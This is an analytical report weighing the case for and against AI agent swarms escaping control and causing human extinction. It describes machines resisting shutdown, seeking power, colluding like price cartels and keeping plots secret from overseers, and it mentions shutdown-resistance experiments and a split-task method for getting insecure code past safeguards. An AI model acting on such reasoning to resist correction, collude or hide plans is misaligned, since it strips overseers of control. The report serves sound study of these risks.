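# Could self-organising machines cause human extinction? The arguments for and against

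## What the claim says and where it came from

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) fear that AI systems could form groups of their own, escape human control and bring about the death of every human being. Others dismiss the idea as science fiction, as marketing by the companies that sell AI, or as a distraction from harms that people already feel, such as lost jobs. The fear is older than electronic computers. It also bundles several claims together, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest. Taken apart, it has four steps:

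1. AI systems coordinate with one another without anyone having told them to.
2. What they jointly pursue conflicts with human interests.
3. People cannot stop them.
4. The result is human extinction, and not something less.

The claim is true only if all four steps are. If each step had an even chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the whole claim would have a one in sixteen chance, or about 6%. This figure only illustrates how quickly the probability falls as conditions are added, and is not an estimate. The four steps also don't cover every way AI could kill people. A single system acting alone would need no coordination, and a person who used AI to build a weapon would not need most of the steps. Other worries about AI may therefore remain even if this claim is false. The rest of this report examines each step in turn.

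### Agents, copies and swarms

A present-day AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Developers train it by running it on a vast body of text and on practice tasks, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its output. When given a piece of text, the model produces more text, and on its own it stops after answering a question.

An AI agent is a program that puts such a model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of actions it may take, such as opening a web page, running a command or sending a message. The model writes its next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. An agent repairing software might run it, read the error, change a line and run it again, dozens of times, with little or no human approval in between. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) identifies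 the same three functions (sensing, decision-making and intervention) in any working control loop, whether a person, an organisation or a machine runs it.

Because the model is a file, its owner can run many copies, called instances, at once. With enough computers, thousands can work at the same time. They all have the same training, but each has its own task and memory. Information that one instance has just read reaches another only through some link between them, such as a shared file or a message channel.

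A swarm is a group of many agents that exchange information and divide work among themselves. The claim requires self-organisation, which means coordination that arises among agents without a human or a central program arranging it. Developers often build swarms in which a central program assigns the work, but people are not afraid of that kind of coordination.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

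Loss of control, takeover and extinction are different events. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect important AI systems. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. Extinction is the death of everyone. If a few hundred agents kept running on servers that nobody could trace, their owners would have lost control of them, but the agents might have no power over anything except those servers. A takeover need not kill anyone, and a catastrophe that killed most people would not be extinction.

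Researchers use "loss of control" in different ways. Chin and colleagues complain that even people who write about it at length seldom establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society could lose control because AI had disrupted its food supply, even if no AI system had gained control of anything and the systems responsible were far below superintelligence. That warning is useful, but the definition is broader than the claim about self-organising machines needs. Here "loss of control" keeps its narrower meaning of losing control over the AI systems themselves.

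The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defines an existential disaster as any event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A future in which humanity survives but is powerless for ever could meet that definition. So a high estimate of existential risk, or of what people call p(doom), is not necessarily a high estimate of extinction risk.

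### Machines as successors, machines as killers

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1863 as a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, describing machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and was shaped by its usefulness to people, as animals are shaped by natural selection. He wrote that machines were gaining ground every day and thought they would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

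Butler did not expect the machines to kill anyone, because they needed people to build, feed and repair them. He allowed that this might change if machines ever learned to reproduce. He thought people would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better for it. The "war to the death" in his letter is one he urges people to wage against every machine, and he adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also considers the prospects for courtship between steam engines in the same letter. But the takeover he describes does not involve extinction or a conspiracy by the machines, only people spending more and more of their lives tending them.

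The idea of extinction came from a play that Karel Čapek wrote in 1920 and that opened in Prague early the next year. In the English version, Čapek (1923), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an island factory makes artificial workers, called robots, from synthetic living matter. At the start of the story, the robots threaten jobs, because each one replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour. When Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, the general manager, Domin, agrees and promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will have to work.

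Instead, workers in America revolt and smash the robots, people give the robots firearms to use against the rebels, and governments buy robots as soldiers. Human births stop. The universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, and armies and manufacturers keep ordering more. Then the robots set up their own organisation at Le Havre. Domin cannot understand it, because there had been "no agitator, no one". The robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and circulate an order to kill all mankind but save the factories, since work must not stop. They spare only Alquist, because he is a worker.

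The story therefore combines the fear for jobs with the fear of extinction, and it contains all four steps. Its characters argue about which step mattered. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more like people, and he blames their hatred on that. Busman, the business manager, calculates that there is only one altered robot to every million ordinary ones, which he thinks is too few to matter. He blames the number of robots and the demand for them. Domin had planned to prevent the robots from coordinating by building a factory in every country, making robots of different colours and languages that could never understand one another and so could never combine.

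Butler's argument from dependence also appears in the play, but with a worse ending. The robots cannot make more robots without a secret formula that only people hold. They kill nearly everyone anyway, the formula burns, and the robots face dying out too. Machines' dependence on people therefore protects people only if the machines act on it. None of this is evidence about AI, and Čapek disliked how much attention critics gave the robots. In a reply quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he said he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

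### From fiction to forecast

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, was thinking about real machines. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and said that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He already had more than one machine in mind, and imagined them conversing with each other to sharpen their wits. In another warning from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humanity should still feel greatly humbled. Turing forecast a loss of supremacy rather than extinction, and he said little about why the machines would use their position against anyone.

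Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a mechanism that required no hostility. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of checkers programs that learned from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

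Wiener worried partly about speed. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding takes time, and a fast machine may finish its work before anyone realises they should switch it off. He also worried about purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that don't sell. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory could win on points in a way the country would not survive. Anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must therefore be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wiener saw the same difficulty in slavery, where the owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience.

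Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known of those checkers programs, and he replied in Science four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

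This is a good reply to Čapek, whose robots resent their masters, but a weaker one to Wiener, whose bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. The point about rules is also weaker today. Samuel's program adjusted the weights on factors that a person had chosen in advance, whereas the developers of today's models do not write the rules by which a model chooses its next action. They train the model, then test it to find out how it behaves.

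Samuel held to his view. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later position an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", although he also expected computers to soon enter many of the fields that Wiener had considered closed to them. His judgement of Wiener's fears is fair for the twenty years he was looking back on. But computers in those years mostly followed step-by-step instructions, so the period is a poor guide to agents that choose their own steps.

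### One superintelligence or many machines

The most widely known version of the fear comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing's. He imagined a machine that surpassed every human being at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In his 1965 paper he concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added, in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

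Writers who quote Good often drop the condition about docility, as Gizmodo points out. They also tend to omit the paper's opening statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good was hopeful in 1965 but less so later. According to a Roanoke College course page that draws on James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he came to think that "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition made it impossible to keep the machines from taking over.

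The intelligence explosion became the starting point for later work such as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Until recently, the most discussed version of the fear involved a single superintelligent machine, far ahead of humanity at nearly everything. But Good himself had written about many machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He expected them to exchange information much faster than a human committee can talk, by a method they would suggest themselves. If the link were tight enough, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves into one, and he welcomed this as a possible route to world government. He worried instead about machines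 that stayed separate and came into conflict. He also predicted that low-grade robots would cause unemployment, and hoped that the machines would propose policies to make up for it.

The number of machines matters more than Good's remark suggests. A single superintelligence would not need to coordinate with other machines, so the argument depends on whether it can exist, what it would pursue and whether people could contain it. In a swarm, separate instances with separate memories would also have to find one another, agree on a goal and keep pursuing it without people breaking up the arrangement. But no member would need exceptional intelligence, because numbers, speed and division of labour could make up for much of what each one lacked, and switching off one machine would not stop the others. The spread of AI agents and a 2026 incident involving agents and a message board have made the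 swarm version of the argument more pressing.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the most widely reported public warning, the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence of 22 words called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no explanation of how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it with one machine in mind, or many, or a person misusing AI.

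Hundreds of people signed the statement, including more than 100 professors of AI. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, who have both won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, which prompted much of the suspicion about marketing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for studying the present-day harms of AI, objected that some of those promoting the danger were the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

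## Would machines have a reason to remove humans?

Machines that coordinate with one another endanger people only if their goals conflict with what people need. In Čapek's play the conflict comes from resentment, but few researchers who fear extinction today expect machines to resent anyone. Their arguments are about machines' goals, and a machine can have a goal without having feelings. It has one if it keeps acting to bring about some outcome and finds another way when something blocks the first.

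Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three motives. Hostility means that the machine's aim is to harm people. Indifference means that the machine pursues something else and gives no weight to harming people when it compares its options. Over-persistence means that it pursues an assigned task further than the person who assigned it wanted, for example by switching off a monitor that slows the work down. Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody buys, is a case of over-persistence.

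### The same means for almost any end

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture given the year before, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. Suppose the robot chooses whichever actions lead to the most chess. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more games, so plans that prevent this score higher than plans that allow it, even though the robot doesn't value survival for its own sake. Breaking into other machines, copying itself onto them and taking their computing power also score well, because they lead to more chess. Omohundro thought the result would resemble "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

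It would also protect its goal. Omohundro imagined a system that values books, to which an arsonist gives the new goal of burning them. Judged by its current goal, a future spent burning books is about as bad as a future can be, so the system has a reason to resist the change. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the claim is about what happens if designers do nothing to counteract them.

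Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, called instrumental goals, help achieve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

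Together the two theses imply that a machine can be dangerous without malice. A machine that calculates pi can use more matter and energy to calculate more digits, and it has a reason to remove threats to the calculation. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". Such a machine might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, but it would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more in a world without people.

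Bostrom's argument works best for a single superintelligence with no serious rivals. He concedes that competition between powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands, and that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks efficient technology for it. He also points out that software can copy itself exactly, so an instance may have little reason to protect its own existence if others will pursue the same goal. A swarm would then try to preserve its shared goal, and any one member could be expendable.

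### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for a simplified world in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. That world has a finite list of states, a set of actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns each state a number for its value to the agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that earn the most reward possible.

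A small example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody switches it off and it stays off for ever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction from which it can settle permanently in a workshop or in a garden. Only the place where it ends up matters. Take three different rewards, say 0, 1 and 2, and distribute them among the three end states in every possible way:

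| Reward for being off | Reward for the workshop | Reward for the garden | Best move at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Right |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, because the agent should go left and be switched off only if "off" is the most rewarding state. If going right led to a hundred places to settle instead of two, going left would be best in only one case in 101.

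In the theorem, "most" refers to a count within families of reward functions. Turner and colleagues form each family by taking one reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, at least as many reward functions in every family favour going right as favour going left. If the right also has extra options that some reward function would favour, the balance tips towards the right.

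They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. In symbols:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the greatest total reward that can be obtained from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. E means the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If every state's reward is drawn at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, being switched off has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such draws.

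Turner and colleagues show that the result is not true by definition by constructing a case in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. The pattern still holds in many familiar settings. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

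This result implies less about the AI systems people actually build than the paper's title suggests. The proof counts every shuffled reward function equally, whereas developers try to choose good ones. It covers optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from anyone else.

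Alexander Turner, the lead author, later criticised the paper. Reward determines how the training program adjusts a model's numbers, but the finished model won't necessarily pursue reward. On his website, TurnTrout, he writes that the first paper mistakenly equates reward with the model's goal "super strongly", and he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about the problem. A 2022 sequel doesn't require policies to be optimal. It relies instead on what Turner calls retargetability, which means that if changing a setting can point a decision procedure at different outcomes, most settings will point it towards the largest group of outcomes. This applies even to an agent that picks a few plans at random and follows the best of them. Turner thinks the sequel has a chance of applying to realistic systems, but by September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical problem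 of making AI safe and worried more about misuse.

### Does a machine need an instinct to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the claim that having a goal would lead a machine to fight for its survival. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and primates like us used intelligence to gain dominance. AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Elephants suggested to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, because female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates.

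This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be ambitious. But Bostrom also holds that intelligence does not determine goals, and this answer does not refute his next step. He had already complained that the word "drive" misleads people. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet most people file one because not filing would get in the way of things they do want.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point in a public exchange with LeCun after the article appeared. He described a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. However unlikely the person is to interfere, the machine's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it any instincts.

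LeCun replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee would lose its reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could correct the objective if it caused harm. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had maximised clicks among billions of users before it changed the objective. He took this as proof that capable people put the wrong objective into powerful systems, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice and fix the mistake. Both are right about Facebook, but its software did nothing to prevent the fix. By this point they disagreed about whether people would always get a chance to correct a wrong objective, and no longer about whether a machine could have a reason to resist them.

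LeCun has not changed his mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported his position in Fortune in October 2026. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, meaning closed-off computing environments with holes in them. Later in October, at an event in Seoul, he called AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These arguments about containment and ability would hold even if machines had a motive to remove humans, and they give no reason to think that a more capable machine in a leakier sandbox would lack one.

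Natural selection could also favour self-preservation, without any reasoning about goals, if the systems that spread are the ones people find hardest to remove. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says the debate has neglected this route and focused on instrumental convergence instead.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more damaging objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He is arguing against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which, with many hedges, calls existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of building such a machine.

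Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to upgrade itself or hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. Bostrom's argument requires that pursuing such things would be rational, which does not follow from their being useful. Supporters sometimes answer that a superintelligence could get resources with little downside. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent does not want, so nobody can know the downsides are small without knowing what the agent wants.

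He then calculates which actions a machine with randomly chosen desires would prefer. Between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow for more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

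The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that keeping options open is different from staying alive. Suppose a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of destruction. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its available plans begin with roulette, so random desires will usually favour playing. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

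Gallow's critique defeats the claim that catastrophe follows by default from intelligence plus any goal. It is less effective against a narrower claim about the agents companies build. Companies design these agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, rather than giving them random desires, and an agent that plans over weeks has more use for continued operation and computing power than one that fetches milk. Gallow agrees that a machine inclined to keep its desires might not let people shut it down to change them. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that answering the question requires evidence about what desires future AI systems will have, if any.

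### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals its developers intend, so developers cannot reliably leave out dangerous ones. Because developers train a model instead of writing its rules, they do not know what the numbers inside it represent. Many different goals could produce the same good scores in training, and which one a system ends up with is almost a matter of chance. These goals would lead to different behaviour only later, when the system had options it never had in training.

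Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and those people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for could hardly have predicted either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to seem just as strange to its makers, and they think almost no strange preference is best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people. The superintelligence would then kill people as a side effect of other projects, or to prevent them from building a rival machine.

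The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, shows that what is scored can differ from what is intended. But a goal can differ from the intended one without being wildly different. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the idea that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. Evolution is also a poor model of AI development, because companies can inspect their models before release and train them on a vast record of what people care about. However, inspection would not reveal a model that had learned to behave well only when tested. The analogy doesn't support the certainty in the book's title, but the basic problem the book describes is real.

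### Do language models have goals at all?

The arguments so far assume that a machine has lasting goals. Many sceptics deny this of language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". A comment published by the newsletter Human Progress adds that the same model resists shutdown in one experiment and complies in another, depending on how its instructions are worded. The commenter sees this as role-play, since a lasting goal of staying alive ought to persist when the wording changes.

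This objection is a good reason not to read too much into experiments in which models interfere with their own shutdown or that of other models. It is an even stronger argument against the idea of a swarm. If a few words can change what an instance pursues, thousands of instances given different tasks and texts are unlikely to pursue one hidden purpose for months.

But a reply to the comment accepts that today's models have no stable drive for self-preservation and argues that they don't need one to be dangerous. An agent that deletes a file while playing a role has still deleted the file. The instrumental argument requires only that the agent pursues its task long enough to meet an obstacle and treats a person as that obstacle. The text that models imitate also includes a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers, so role-play could lead to hostility, which the theories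 of Omohundro and Bostrom do not predict. After training models to imitate text, developers reward them for completing tasks, and the objection will apply less as developers get better at making agents that stay on task for days.

### From staying switched on to killing everyone

A firm goal and a reason to resist shutdown do not by themselves give a machine a reason to kill everyone. Zador argued in the exchange with Russell that attacking people is risky because they would fight back, and that a machine too powerful for them to threaten would have many other ways to protect itself, such as putting its off switch out of reach. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. He is right that this would be a loss of control, but Zador's point still counts against extinction. There is a considerably better case that a machine would have a motive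 to escape human control than that it would have one to exterminate people.

A machine would have a reason to kill or ruin everyone only if doing so provided something it could not get otherwise. Removing a threat will rarely be enough of a reason, since most people threaten no machine and a powerful one could disarm the rest. A demand for resources is a broader reason, because it also affects people who pose no danger. As Yudkowsky writes in a line Gallow quotes, the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". For this to be a reason to remove everyone, the machine's demand for matter and energy must have no practical limit, and it must have the technology to take them from the whole planet and be able to do without human labour. Butler's point about dependence applies here, because machines that need people to run power stations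 and chip factories have an instrumental reason to keep them alive until something can replace them.

Bostrom has a counterexample to LeCun's point about the coffee, that a limited task would rule all this out. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep counting them. Each check adds a little certainty, so if the machine faces no penalty for using resources and has no other action it ranks higher, it never has a reason to stop. A deadline, a penalty for using resources or a rule that "good enough" ends the task would stop the checking. Over-persistence alone could therefore lead agents to break rules, damage property or evade their supervisors, but it leads to extinction only if the task has no effective limit and human lives carry no weight against it.

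The extinction claim therefore requires machines to be either hostile or almost completely indifferent to human survival. A machine that gave human survival even a modest fixed weight might still seize power to pursue its other goals, but it would have a reason to leave people alive whenever sparing them did little to hinder those goals. In a group of machines, the indifference would also have to be widely shared, because any members that cared about human lives would have a reason to warn people or obstruct the others.

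## Could many machines act as one against people?

Machines that shared a dangerous goal would still have to act together to achieve it. Large human conspiracies often fail because their members fall out over the proceeds, misunderstand one another or go to the police. Machines may have fewer of these problems, since many members of a swarm could be copies of a single model.

### Coordination without a leader

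Agents can divide up work without a leader or messaging one another if they have a shared place to leave notes, which computer scientists call a blackboard. Each agent reads the board, solves whatever part of the problem it can and writes back the result with a label so that others can find it and build on it. The pattern dates back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system from 1980.

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes agents that came to work this way without anyone planning it. Ten engineers from the consultancy Thoughtworks spent four days using agents to build software that helps an airline recover from disruptions, such as a broken plane or a sick crew member. The agents kept their plans in the same store as the code, and the engineers told them to save their work there continually so that errors would show up early. As a side effect, each agent could see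 how far the others had got. When one marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left that line alone, and when it finished, they read its notes and carried on from there. The engineers noticed this and began to rely on it.

It did not last. The constant saving overloaded the system that tested the code, so the engineers had the agents save less often. The agents then no longer got a steady flow of updates. Edwards-Alexander doubts he could reliably prompt agents into doing it again. The agents decided how to divide the work, but people gave them the goal and the specification.

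Conventions can let agents coordinate without communicating. Drivers avoid collisions by all keeping to the same side of the road, and either side works. To test what happens when conventions differ, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together the two failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in only two. Copies of one model avoid this problem because they start out with the same conventions.

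Division of labour can give a group abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of agents producing a financial report. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a fourth hands out these tasks and combines the results. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of less capable agents, which they call "patchwork AGI".

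Such a network would have advantages over a human organisation. Its members could exchange information faster, copies of one model would be less likely to work against each other, and a coordinating agent could deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. The network might form gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better program for distributing tasks. It might also form without such a program, if agents could find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice at first. They suggest watching for tasks that only groups of agents can do, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

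This hypothesis describes what a network could do but doesn't explain why it would turn against people. Hammond and colleagues consider whether a group could also acquire a goal that none of its members has. A single termite has no plan for a mound, but the colony's behaviour is easier to predict if we assume the colony is trying to build one. Similarly, bots that each try to keep people on a social network could together shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues call this speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of dangerous collective agency among advanced AI agents.

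### Cooperation that nobody wants

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways that groups of agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, like the two drivers who pulled over in different directions. In conflict, agents with partly different goals end up with a worse result than they could have agreed on. In one test, language models had to share resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best of the 15 models exhausted the resources in nearly half of its runs. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to.

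The extinction claim requires collusion on a huge scale, which miscoordination would hinder. But as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, miscoordination should become rarer and collusion could become easier.

Collusion can happen without a secret meeting. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted prices in response to competitors, the weather and past sales. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% after the software was introduced. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted to each other and kept prices high, at drivers' expense.

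### Why large conspiracies tend to fail

In the standard theory of price cartels, the threat of a price war holds a group of rivals together. Suppose that n equal firms agree to keep prices high and share a total profit of 1 in each round, so that each earns 1/n. A firm that cheats by charging slightly less wins all the customers and earns the whole 1, but only for one round. The others then start a permanent price war, and no firm makes a profit again.

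The choice depends on δ, the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now, and the same profit a round later is worth 81. Staying in the cartel is therefore worth

(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))

Cheating is worth 1, so a member gains nothing by cheating if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Each member's share is smaller in a larger cartel, so its members must be more patient.

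A plot also gets harder to keep secret as the group grows. If each member independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of members. The largest group below is about the size of the one in the 2026 message-board incident.

| Members | Lowest δ at which cheating does not pay | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 98% |
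| 10 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 1,200 | about 0.999 | about 6 in a million |

A plot with 1,200 members has an even chance of staying secret only if each member's chance of exposing it is no more than about one in 1,700.

These figures are less reassuring when the members are machines than when they are people, even if every machine acts only in its own interest. δ can be read as the chance that the arrangement survives another round, in which case the members must expect it to last at least n rounds. A cartel that sets prices once a year could not count on lasting 1,200 rounds, but agents that act once a second would need only 20 minutes.

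A swarm can also keep a plan secret if most of its members don't know about it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that split harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. When asked for code with a security hole, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, because the capable model did difficult work that looked harmless by itself. A person designed this arrangement, but a swarm could divide its work in the same way. If only 12 of its 1,200 members knew enough to expose the plan, it would have an 89% chance of staying secret.

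### When the members are copies

Both calculations assume that the members are separate parties, but copies of one model may not be. A firm cheats on a cartel because it wants the profit for itself. If 1,200 copies all pursue a single outcome, such as keeping a particular program running, no copy can gain at the others' expense, so they need no patience to keep the cartel together.

The secrecy calculation also assumes that each member decides independently. If all the copies would make the same choice, they are in effect making one decision, and the plot has a 99% chance of staying secret whether there are two copies or 1,200. A real swarm would probably fall between these two cases, since each copy reads different text, and something in that text could lead one copy to reveal the plot while others stay silent.

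But identical training does not guarantee a shared aim. Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents that seek the same outcome from agents that each seek the same thing for themselves. Two players on a team may both want the team to win, while two runners may each want a gold medal that only one can have. Copies that each try to get a high score on their own task are more like the runners.

Some philosophers think that even these rivals should cooperate if they are similar enough. Suppose two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If one agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p, it can expect 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from cheating, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality"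 in 1983. Critics object that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that cheating scores higher whatever the other agent does. Experiments are needed to show which of these arguments a model's copies would act on.

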